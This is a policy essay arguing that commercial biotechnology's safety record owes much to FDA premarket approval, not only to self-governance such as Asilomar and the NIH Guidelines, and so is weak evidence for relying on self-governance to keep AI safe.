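# FDA approval and the safety of commercial biotechnology: how far the precedent applies to AI

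## The argument and the background it needs

Commercial biotechnology is the business of making and selling products from living cells and altered DNA. It grew out of recombinant DNA, a technique developed in the early 1970s for joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and its first companies mostly wanted to sell medical products. In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. This kind of legal rule is called a premarket gate. Biotechnology also has a tradition of self-governance, in which scientists or companies set themselves rules that the law doesn't require. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who cite biotechnology as a model often mean this self-governance.

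Biotechnology is an appealing precedent for AI because both are dual-use, and private companies developed biotechnology safely, on the usual telling. The knowledge that yields a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, published in The Hill, Christopher Caine and David Beier cite this precedent to urge Congress not to overregulate AI. Beier had been a senior executive at Amgen and Genentech, two early biotechnology companies. Caine and Beier write that after the discovery of genome editing in 2012, society chose forbearance and temporary pauses, while responsible companies relied on "public trust, self-regulation and responsible restraint".

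In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky starts from the same record and wants more regulation. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Javorsky writes that "we have gotten it right" in biotechnology through a mixture of prohibitions, regulations, ethics and norms, and gives much of the credit to the treaty that banned biological weapons. The other essay credits restraint but not law, and neither essay mentions the FDA.

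### The rival explanation

Putting the FDA back into the story gives an argument in six steps:

1. Commercial biotechnology has a good safety record.
2. Self-governance did not bind the companies, and it mostly concerned laboratory research.
3. The FDA's premarket gate did bind what most of the companies wanted to sell.
4. That gate, with the trials and the delay it imposed, explains much of the good record.
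5. General-purpose AI models, which can do many unrelated tasks and which developers do not sell for one stated purpose, face no such gate.
6. So the record of biotechnology is weak evidence that self-governance will keep AI safe.

The argument leaves open whether self-governance would work for AI. It concludes only that biotechnology cannot settle the question, because the industry had self-governance and FDA approval at the same time, so its safety record is little evidence of what either would have achieved alone.

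Premise 4, on what caused the record, is the hardest to establish. The scientists' rules were meant to keep organisms from escaping a laboratory, while the FDA's were meant to keep medicines from poisoning or failing the people who take them. FDA approval can therefore explain an absence of poisoned patients far better than an absence of escaped bacteria. But the conclusion does not depend on premise 4. If the record is good mainly because engineered bacteria were never very dangerous, self-governance would deserve no extra credit, and the record would still be a poor guide to AI. That explanation would instead weaken a further lesson some people want to draw, that AI ought to have its own FDA. To refute the conclusion, a defender of self-governance has to show that companies followed rules nobody could enforce, and that following them prevented harm.

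### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

The scientists who first joined DNA from different organisms did not know how the results would behave. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and with sequences from viruses that can cause cancer. Another concern was that many of these scientists were biochemists, who had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

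In 1973 a group of researchers wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to observe a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until an international conference could assess them. But at a 1973 meeting on the hazards of virus research, Francis Black of Yale had argued that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the effort to control cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes his speech at length.

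The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, written ten years later, describes two camps: scientists who wanted research to go ahead without guidelines, and scientists who thought the dangers called for restrictions, or at least preferred their own restrictions to an outsider's. The second camp won and settled on two principles, that researchers should build containment into an experiment's design and that the containment should match the estimated risk. The decision was partly self-interested, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that participants feared "heavy legislation" from Congress if they failed to agree. The same article says Asilomar was once "the gold standard for self-regulation in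 science", and the meeting is still the standard example.

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, began turning the principles into rules. It became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC. The NIH Guidelines, published in June 1976, sorted experiments by risk and prohibited some. For the rest, they prescribed physical containment, on a scale from P1 to P4, and biological containment, which meant using weakened strains unlikely to spread to people.

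The Guidelines bound institutions that took federal money, so private companies could choose whether to follow them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the industry around Boston, confirms this but describes an exception in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. The city halted recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 while a board of citizens studied it, and in 1977 it adopted somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones. The city's rules were law, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that they covered commercial products as well as laboratory research. Premise 2 is therefore true of the federal Guidelines but false of at least one city where the industry settled.

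The NIH soon loosened its rules. It allowed the forbidden experiments in 1978, though several still needed special permission, and by the mid-1980s nearly 90 percent of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt. Alexander Rich of MIT estimated that between 100,000 and a million experiments had been done worldwide by then, without so much as "a sniffle". Rich took this to mean that the feared hazards had been imaginary, and many scientists agreed. This interpretation is awkward for both sides, because it implies that there was little harm for either the Guidelines or the FDA to prevent.

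### How the FDA got its gate

The FDA's power over products is older than biotechnology, and Congress built it up in three main steps. Before the first step, a 1906 law let companies sell drugs without submitting anything to the government, which bore the burden of proof. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman in Pittsburgh who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes. Officials took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury found in his favor.

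The law of 1938 followed the deaths of 107 people, many of them children, from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that a Tennessee company had made with a chemical relative of antifreeze. (*Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, counts 105.) The law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within a set time, approval was automatic.

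The 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, a German sleeping pill associated with the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. Companies now had to prove with "adequate and well-controlled studies" that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. The FDA also had to approve each application specifically, so an application could no longer take effect just because the agency had not responded.

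Medical devices came last. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had led to thousands of reported injuries, and the FDA says that concern about them spurred interest in a device law. The trade publication MD+DI adds that drafting was already well along when the scandal broke. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. They sorted devices into three classes by risk and required full premarket approval only for the riskiest, Class III, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2013). A new device could also take a lighter route, 510(k) clearance, if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Even before the amendments, the FDA had treated some products that would now count as devices as drugs after 1962 and put them through rigorous approval, according to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's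 Health* (2011).

The NIH Guidelines appeared the following month. The young industry therefore grew up under both new laboratory rules, which were voluntary for companies, and the long-standing requirement that the FDA approve new medicines. To get approval, a company first filed an investigational new drug application (IND) with its animal results and its plans for human trials, which could begin only if the FDA did not object. It then submitted the trial results and manufacturing details in a new drug application (NDA). Vaccines, blood products and similar substances needed a biologics licence instead, which also involved factory inspection and FDA testing of individual lots. Eli Lilly's insulin, made using engineered bacteria, was among the industry's early products to be approved.

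### What approval regulation is

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and Carson Ezell, gives the most careful account of what makes this system distinctive. It defines approval regulation as a regime with two linked parts. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

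The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because it can refuse approval, and this link matters more than either power alone. The agency usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want for its own purposes, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost comes from those tests rather than the final decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has a long-term reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

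Several other arrangements get confused with this one:

- Licensing a firm gives permission to a business, and the business can then bring out new products without asking again. A city that licenses a restaurant does not test each new dish. (A biologics licence is different, despite the name, since it covers a particular product and depends on trial results.)
- Notifying a regulator puts information in official hands without giving anyone the power to say no. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required some AI developers to report test results in this way.
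- Certifying conformity comes before sale, as approval does, but asks whether a product meets a written standard. The European Union's AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems. Nobody has to weigh fresh experimental evidence and decide whether the benefits justify the risks.
- Voluntary testing may be just as rigorous as a clinical trial. But the developer chooses the tests, and can release the product whatever they show.
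- Liability works through the courts after someone has been hurt. It may make a company careful in advance, but the company needs no one's permission to sell.

These can all operate alongside approval, and in medicine several of them do. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA inspects factories, collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale and can order changes to its label, while the courts hear injury claims. Some premarket gates also fall short of approval regulation in the full sense. For example, a device often gets 510(k) clearance through a comparison with an older device, without new clinical trials.

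### Intended use

Whether a product needs FDA approval depends less on what it is than on what the seller offers it for, which lawyers call its intended use. Under the federal statute, which the FDA (2026) quoted in a warning letter to a supplement seller, a product is a drug if it is "intended for use in the cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease".

The principle applies even to walnuts. News & Review's *Drug nuts?* reported that in February 2010 the FDA wrote to Diamond Foods, a California nut packer whose website and packages promoted the omega-3 fats in its walnuts as a way to lower cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. "Because of these intended uses, your walnut products are drugs," the agency wrote, in a passage that The People's Pharmacy reprinted. The same walnuts were food when sold in a bag that made no medical claims.

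This gave the early biotechnology companies little chance of avoiding the FDA. A company that wants doctors to prescribe its product has to say what the product treats, and that claim makes the product subject to FDA regulation. A developer can sell a general-purpose AI model without making any such claim, even if many users ask it about their health.

No other US statute requires approval before such a model goes on sale. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the Trump administration's plans for oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the executive order that followed in June 2026 made the scheme voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. It states that nothing in the section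 on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Practice may have gone further than the text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the resulting system "de facto" licensing in October, when the administration had still not published the framework. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December that three proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, and they think it would mostly write into law what the administration already does. Premise 5 is safe as a claim about statute, but it is less secure than it was a year ago as a claim about what a developer can do in practice.

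## What biotechnology's safety record consists of

The argument assumes that commercial biotechnology has a good safety record. That record covers at least four dangers: an engineered organism could escape from a laboratory or factory, a product could harm the people who use it, an organism could spread in the environment, or someone could use the technology as a weapon. An industry could do well on one of these and badly on another, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. People who praise the record usually treat it as a single thing. For example, in *Innovation and biotechnology* (2025), an editorial marking fifty years since Asilomar, Smyth and Pavlovich urge governments to respect "the 50 years of safety".

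### Escape from a laboratory or factory

The main fear at Asilomar was that organisms would escape from the lab. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have settled in people and spread. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes a prominent worry that such bacteria might cause cancer.

Alexander Rich's count was 100,000 to a million recombinant DNA experiments without a known illness. If every experiment had the same small chance of making someone ill, and nobody fell ill in 100,000 experiments, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance was below about 3 in 100,000. With a million experiments, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. So recombinant DNA work clearly did not routinely make people ill.

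The count is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If an accident had a one-in-a-million chance per experiment, there would be a 90 percent chance of completing 100,000 experiments without one, and a 37 percent chance of completing a million. The experiments also varied in risk. The NIH at first banned the most worrying ones and later exempted most of the rest as low-risk, so Rich's total probably consisted mostly of the safest experiments.

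The count is also reliable only if someone would have noticed an illness and traced it to the laboratory, and Rich cited no survey that had looked for such cases. A survey of about 5,000 laboratories, published in 1951, found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, according to *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023).

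Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal. One common type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections. Only about ten clearly involved recombinant organisms. Nine people pricked themselves with needles carrying recombinant vaccinia, a relative of smallpox that researchers use to carry foreign genes, and one caught a recombinant raccoonpox virus. None of the ten died. Sciensano, the Belgian public health institute, likewise concluded in a study for a Dutch advisory body that engineered organisms account for a "marginal" share of the danger. One reason is that researchers often weaken these organisms or make them unable to reproduce.

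The closest thing to a direct American record is the incident reports that laboratories send to the NIH, which are required only when recombinant DNA is involved. *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (Klotz, 2019) analyses the reports for 2004 to 2017 from laboratories at the second-highest level of containment. The reports covered 128 incidents, two thirds of them due to human error, and 11 infections that staff had not detected or reported at the time.

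Several of those infections had no clear connection to genetic engineering. In 2004, three researchers probably caught tularemia, a serious bacterial disease, because a natural strain had contaminated their stock of a weakened one. In 2006, an annual blood test found that three workers had high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. None had felt ill or could remember an exposure. The university doubted that they had been infected at work, but Klotz thinks it very unlikely that all three caught it elsewhere. If Klotz is right, a count of visible illnesses would have missed three workplace infections.

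Engineered strains have also made people ill. The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of laboratory incident reports from the NIH, which describe hundreds of accidents and a few infections. *Experimenting With Disaster, Part 1* (Hvistendahl, 2022) describes how a graduate student working alone at Washington University caught chikungunya from a mouse infected with a recombinant strain when a needle slipped. Chikungunya, which mosquitoes normally spread, is debilitating in its natural form too, so this was not the new kind of disease that people had feared in the 1970s.

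All of these numbers are probably too low. Klotz calls past reporting to the NIH sporadic, and Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections, but the causes of most such infections are unknown or under-reported. Even where reports exist, the details can be hard to get. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill told the NIH about 28 incidents with engineered organisms between 2015 and mid-2020, six of them involving laboratory-made coronaviruses. It would not tell ProPublica which viruses these were or how researchers had modified them.

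Companies are even harder to assess, because those without federal funds don't have to report to the NIH. The published record therefore mostly covers universities, hospitals and public laboratories, and provides little evidence about the commercial laboratories in premise 1.

A leak from a factory can do more damage than one from a laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes of pathogens, four of them from vaccine plants. In 2019, bacteria leaked from a plant in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. The leak infected 10,528 people. The review does not describe the bacterium as recombinant, but the plant was making a biological product on a large scale, as many biotechnology companies do.

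Nobody has shown that an engineered organism started an epidemic, though the origin of covid-19 is still in dispute. The laboratory record looks good, but that judgment rests mainly on large disasters, which are hard to miss. Records of smaller accidents are too incomplete to show how often they happen.

### Harm to people who use the product

The Asilomar scientists worried more about laboratory workers, the public and the environment than about patients. Once companies began making medicines in bacteria, the FDA worried, according to the National Academies, that bacterial toxins might contaminate a drug or that the engineered organism might be genetically unstable. It therefore treated every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if an identical substance was already on sale.

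The evidence about users is the best of the four, because regulators publish the actions they take on approved medicines. Between January 1995 and June 2007, regulators in the United States and the European Union approved 174 biologics, not counting vaccines, allergy products and products for transfusion. By June 2008 they had taken 82 safety actions on 41 of them (about 24 percent). Most were warning letters to doctors and other health professionals, and 19 were boxed warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a label. Regulators withdrew none of the 174 for safety reasons.

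Problems often took years to appear. A biologic had a 14 percent chance of receiving at least one safety action within three years of approval and a 29 percent chance within ten years. The first product in a class was also much more likely to receive one than later products in that class. Many of the warnings were about infections, which makes sense because many biologics work by altering the immune system.

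Newer studies have similar findings. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, followed all 560 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the agency had taken safety actions on 130 of them, or 23 percent. Among products approved since late 2013, conventional small-molecule drugs received their first action in about a quarter of the time that biologics did, so biologics do not seem unusually dangerous. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* covers a major group of biologics. Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made versions of the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. New boxed warnings appeared at a rate of about 3.4 percent a year, and most followed an earlier, milder warning from the FDA.

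These figures count regulatory actions, not injured patients. A regulator that monitors products more closely will issue more warnings, and a medicine with a warning about a rare side effect can still be a good one. A "good record" here means that doctors and regulators found most of the risks tolerable given the benefits, and kept finding new risks after approval. Every product in these studies had passed premarket review, so the studies cannot show how patients would have fared without it.

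### Spread in the environment

People in the 1970s also worried about new plant diseases and organisms that might upset an ecosystem. Grace compares the sudden appearance of an engineered organism to the arrival of a species from another continent, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes disastrous.

Rich's count is almost no evidence about this danger, because the experiments were done indoors. The National Academies describe three outdoor tests that the NIH approved between 1981 and 1983, none of which had taken place by 1985, ten years after Asilomar. The first involved corn that turned out not to be ready, and technical problems stopped the second, which involved tobacco and tomatoes. The third would have released bacteria modified to reduce frost damage, but a federal judge blocked it after a public interest group sued.

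Engineered crops went on sale in the mid-1990s, so the record of their commercial use outdoors is about thirty years long. Nobody has documented an ecological disaster from them. But most of that record covers a few crops that farmers plant and harvest, which are a poor guide to microbes or animals that could spread without help. Introduced species can also take decades to become pests.

Scientists disagree about how reassuring the evidence is. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of the technology, published a statement rejecting the claim of a "scientific consensus" on the safety of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The statement is evidence of disagreement, not of harm. A more practical problem is that developers produce most of the safety data and often keep part of it confidential. Public funders have paid for some independent work. *A decade of EU-funded GMO research*,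 for example, includes projects on how insect-killing crops affect pollinators and other insects they are not meant to kill.

### Deliberate misuse

According to Grace, the Asilomar organisers explicitly excluded military uses from the conference, although some people were already worried about them. Johnson and Prosnitz (2017), in *Workshop Summary for Maintaining Innovation and Security in Biotechnology*, write instead that the conference "explicitly addressed security issues". They give no source, and the conference's principles were about containing accidents.

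People continued to misuse biology after biotechnology arrived. Johnson and Prosnitz mention the Iraqi weapons programme discovered after the first Gulf War, Russia's admission that it had developed biological weapons, and the anthrax letters of 2001. None of these weapons was a commercial product, and no publicly known attack has used an engineered organism. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace in 2015 that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. But two years later Johnson and Prosnitz warned that newer techniques had made it possible in principle to build novel pathogens from scratch.

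Evidence about misuse is the weakest. Governments hide weapons programmes, so outsiders may learn of one only after a war or a confession. If there have been few attacks, the law may be deterring people, the weapons may be hard to make, or few people may want to make them. Even a long period without attacks would not be very reassuring, because a single successful one could do more harm than all the laboratory accidents so far.

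### Which institutions dealt with which danger

Different institutions dealt with each danger, and the FDA was central to only one of them.

| Danger | Main rules and institutions | What FDA approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a laboratory or factory | NIH Guidelines, local laws such as Cambridge's, federal rules for laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Some checks on factories, mainly to protect the product |
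| Harm to users | FDA approval, monitoring after sale, injury lawsuits | Direct control over what companies may sell |
| Spread in the environment | Environmental Protection Agency for certain microbes, Department of Agriculture for plants, animals and microbes important to farming, NIH review of outdoor tests | Little |
| Deliberate misuse | Treaties against biological weapons, export controls, federal rules for laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Almost nothing |

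FDA regulation and the prevention of leaks overlap mainly in factories. An FDA inspector who finds careless work may well prevent a leak, but the inspection is mainly meant to ensure that the medicine is pure and potent. A plant could make excellent medicine and still endanger its neighbours. In Lanzhou, people caught brucellosis from a leak at a vaccine plant without having used the vaccine.

The FDA also had no say over most of the experiments that worried people at Asilomar. A university laboratory could create a dangerous organism without ever applying to sell a medicine, and someone building a weapon would be unlikely to apply for a licence. Premarket approval therefore cannot explain why there has been no known engineered epidemic. Laboratory rules, treaties, technical difficulty and luck are better explanations, as is the possibility that the danger was never large. Premise 4, that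 the FDA deserves credit for much of the good record, can be true only of the safety of people who use medical products, and perhaps to a small extent of the safety of factories.

This also limits what the safety record of medicines can show about AI. Clinical trials measure what a medicine does to the patients who take it. If an AI model helped someone make a weapon, people other than the user would suffer the harm. Decades of reasonably safe medicines are very little evidence about that kind of risk, whether the FDA or the companies deserve the credit.

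## What voluntary rules required of biotechnology companies

Laboratory rules may partly explain why nobody has traced an epidemic to an engineered organism. But the main American rules, the NIH Guidelines, did not bind private companies, so the case for self-governance depends on whether companies followed them anyway, even when that was expensive.

### How the Guidelines worked

Under the 1976 Guidelines, a scientist first had to check whether an experiment was allowed. *The History of FDA Regulation of Biotechnology in the Twentieth Century* (Stepp, 1999) lists six banned categories, including making genes for potent toxins, transferring drug resistance to microbes, releasing engineered organisms outdoors and certain large-scale experiments.

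If the experiment was allowed, the scientist looked up how much containment it needed. This depended on where the DNA came from and which organism would receive it. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the four levels of physical containment, and Stepp adds some details:

- P1 meant ordinary good practice, as in a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients.
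- P2 added restricted access, daily decontamination of work surfaces and safety cabinets for some operations.
- P3 required air to flow into the laboratory from outside, as though the whole room were a giant fume hood.
- P4 required air locks, showers and airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

Biological containment was a second barrier, in case the first failed. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For riskier work, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to submit survival data to the NIH, and the RAC had to approve the strain.

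Each institution with NIH funding also needed its own biosafety committee to oversee the work. From 1978, at least two members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Some experiments also needed approval from the NIH, which the RAC advised. The RAC began with 14 scientists, but the 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or public health.

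Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because they would be easier to revise. But the first version included no procedure for revising it. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he admits that the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced. After December 1978, the NIH changed them about every three months, usually to relax them.

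### Whom the penalty could reach

The only penalty a university faced for breaking the Guidelines was the possible loss of its federal research money, and the NIH had used it just once by 1983, according to McGarity and Bayer (1983) in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies*. The case was apparently that of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 used recombinant DNA in an unauthorised attempt to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that an NIH investigation found Cline had violated both the Guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his chance of winning new ones for three years.

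The Guidelines were not really voluntary for universities. Academic scientists had largely written them, but also depended on grants and so had a strong reason to obey. Universities' compliance is therefore better evidence that rules work when funding depends on them than that self-governance works. A company without federal grants had no such funding to lose by ignoring the Guidelines.

In 1981 David Baltimore and a colleague proposed removing the penalty for universities too, by turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code of practice. The RAC instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress by Judith Johnson (1982). Most experts by then thought the risks had been exaggerated, but the committee still did not want to rely on voluntary compliance alone.

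Some other countries had already gone further than the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, compared the American rules with those of five competitor countries. Britain, West Germany and Switzerland applied their guidelines to all recombinant DNA research, whoever paid for it, and British officials were supposed to inspect laboratories doing the riskier work.

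### Why Congress left companies out

Congress came fairly close to making the Guidelines law for everyone. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure all researchers followed them. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which concluded in 1977 that covering industry would require a new law. Talbot counts 16 bills that year and more than 100 witnesses at the hearings. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

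One dispute was about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Scientists also lobbied hard once they saw the penalties in the early drafts, and Fredrickson writes that legislators' enthusiasm cooled over the next two years. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the scientists' adoption of fairly strict guidelines had partly forestalled legislation, as participants at Asilomar had hoped. A much milder bill in 1980 would only have required companies and other researchers outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

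The threat of a law makes the companies' behaviour in these years harder to interpret. A company that openly ignored the Guidelines in 1977 would have given Kennedy and his allies a strong argument for their bills, so good conduct at that time partly shows how companies behave when Congress is about to regulate them. Their conduct in the early 1980s, when a law had become unlikely, is better evidence about self-governance.

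Congress would not require companies to follow the NIH Guidelines or similar rules, but several state and local governments did. Cambridge appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA at the time. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended the NIH rules with a few additions. Talbot also names Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley and Emeryville, along with New York State and Maryland, as places that made the Guidelines mandatory or passed similar laws. But the list does not include South San Francisco, where Genentech was based, or Indianapolis, the home of Eli Lilly.

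### The plan to enforce the Guidelines through the FDA

The government had another way to make companies follow the Guidelines, and it did not require Congress to act. Companies needed the FDA's permission to sell a drug, so the FDA could in principle have refused to deal with those that ignored the Guidelines. The FDA would then have been using premarket approval to enforce the scientists' own rules, and it would have been much harder to separate the effects of self-governance from those of FDA approval.

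Joseph Califano was the secretary of the department that contained both the NIH and the FDA. According to Fredrickson, when the revised Guidelines came out in December 1978, Califano took steps to have the FDA and other regulators use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research. Fredrickson saw this as a possible alternative to a new law. On 22 December, the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations. Stepp writes that the idea was to build the Guidelines into the requirements for clinical trials.

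But the FDA "quickly retreated", in Stepp's words, as critics attacked the Guidelines and the NIH kept relaxing them. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the agency "will not require compliance with the NIH Guidelines as a condition of approval". The FDA did suggest that manufacturers generally follow them.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says instead that the FDA and other agencies "compelled" the few private laboratories then using the technique to follow the Guidelines, but it gives no example. The Office of Technology Assessment's account is more convincing because it comes from a detailed study, written at the time, of how the FDA treated these products. The 1978 announcement may still have made some companies more careful, since a company planning to apply for approval years later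 could not have known that the FDA would drop the idea, but this is speculation.

### What companies did without compulsion

In January 1980 the NIH added a part to the Guidelines called "Voluntary Compliance", which let companies register experiments, ask what the rules meant and have new host organisms certified. The NIH also explained how it would protect the companies' trade secrets. Genentech and Eli Lilly both sent proposals to the RAC. Walters recalls that the committee had to decide for the first time whether to close its meetings to protect confidential information. Fredrickson encouraged the members to take on this work until the FDA and other agencies could develop their own oversight.

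Most companies seem to have followed the Guidelines. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most of industry had decided to do so. Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment found that companies thought compliance was in their own interest, and it knew of no publicised violation. This counts in favour of self-governance, because no federal law required these companies to comply.

The evidence of compliance would be stronger if someone independent had been checking. Local biosafety committees did nearly all the monitoring, and each company set up its own. Outsiders would rarely have heard about a violation unless it caused an accident or an employee spoke up. Companies also had reasons to be careful that had little to do with the Guidelines. The National Academies point out that the threat of large damages in court can be a strong incentive for safety, and a company that had ignored the accepted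 rules would have had difficulty defending itself after an accident.

The best test of voluntary compliance is the rule on "large-scale" cultures, because it would have cost companies the most. It applied to any culture of more than 10 or 20 litres. An academic can learn a lot about a gene from a small flask of bacteria, but a company has to grow bacteria in large tanks to make enough of a drug to sell, so it could not get far in developing a product without exceeding that threshold.

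Stepp writes that many corporations agreed to follow most of the Guidelines, but that most of them would not accept the ban on large-scale work. The evidence is public testimony to Congress in 1977 by the president of Cetus, an early biotechnology company, and a representative of the drug manufacturers' trade association.

The NIH then relented, and in 1980 it issued recommendations, not binding on companies, for containing large-scale work. By 1984 the Guidelines called only for a local biosafety committee to review such work. In *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly writes that the company began work on insulin before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial work with recombinant DNA. The company and the government were working out suitable rules while the product was in development.

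A defender of self-governance could reasonably call this sensible cooperation. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. If they were right, a strict ban would have delayed a useful medicine for very little gain in safety. But in that case, the episode doesn't show what companies would have done if the expensive rule had also been necessary. Biotechnology companies never clearly faced that situation, which is the one that matters most for AI.

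### Why the RAC did not suit commercial products

By 1985 several companies had bypassed the RAC and taken their proposals to the agencies that would regulate their products. Bernadine Healy, who had worked on the issue at the White House, thought the RAC was the wrong body to review commercial products. The NIH specialised in basic biomedical research and knew little about engineering, industrial production or ecology. It did not want the job of reviewing them, and Congress had already made other agencies responsible for foods, drugs and chemicals.

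The voluntary rules also had practical problems. The RAC met only four times a year, and its remit covered recombinant DNA but not other genetic techniques, such as fusing cells. Fredrickson also worried that the NIH had limited power to keep companies' data confidential.

Irving Johnson, a Lilly executive, wanted the RAC instead to become the single oversight body for biotechnology, with the rest of the system adjusted to fit. He thought it could call on other NIH institutes and outside consultants for any expertise it lacked, and that it had already dealt with most of the serious general questions. He feared that the proposed alternative, a separate committee at each agency with another committee above them, would mean reviewing everything twice. His support suggests that Lilly found the RAC useful, although the company was also free to ignore its advice.

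The historian Robin Scheffler offers a more basic explanation for the poor fit. According to MIT's summary of his argument, the Asilomar rules were made with academic research in mind, and standards for the industry's products came later. The content of the Guidelines supports him, because containment rules do not address what dose of a drug is safe or whether it works. Scheffler also argues that public debate over safety, and the resulting rules, helped the industry thrive around Boston. Those rules were law in Cambridge, so the industry's success there cannot be credited to self-governance alone.

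### How much credit the Guidelines deserve

The Guidelines did influence how companies worked. They gave companies ready-made containment practices when nobody knew how large the risks were, and the NIH later adapted those practices for factories. According to Walters, Fredrickson was pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the manufacturing plant.

The voluntary rules also helped to win public trust, which the young industry needed. The Office of Technology Assessment credits molecular biologists with gaining the public's confidence by bringing outsiders into their decisions. Fredrickson thought that without prompt federal guidelines, some communities would have regulated or prohibited the research themselves. At a symposium ten years after Asilomar, Joseph Perpich of Meloy Laboratories said that the industry had "promise and products because of them".

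Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, writes that each relaxation of the rules tended to increase public suspicion, because some scientists now had lucrative deals with industry. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the Asilomar model for letting the people who develop a technology set the terms on which everyone else debates it, and note that scientists counted avoiding strict government regulation among its successes. Public trust can help an industry avoid regulation whether or not its products are safe, so trust is a poor measure of how much harm the Guidelines prevented.

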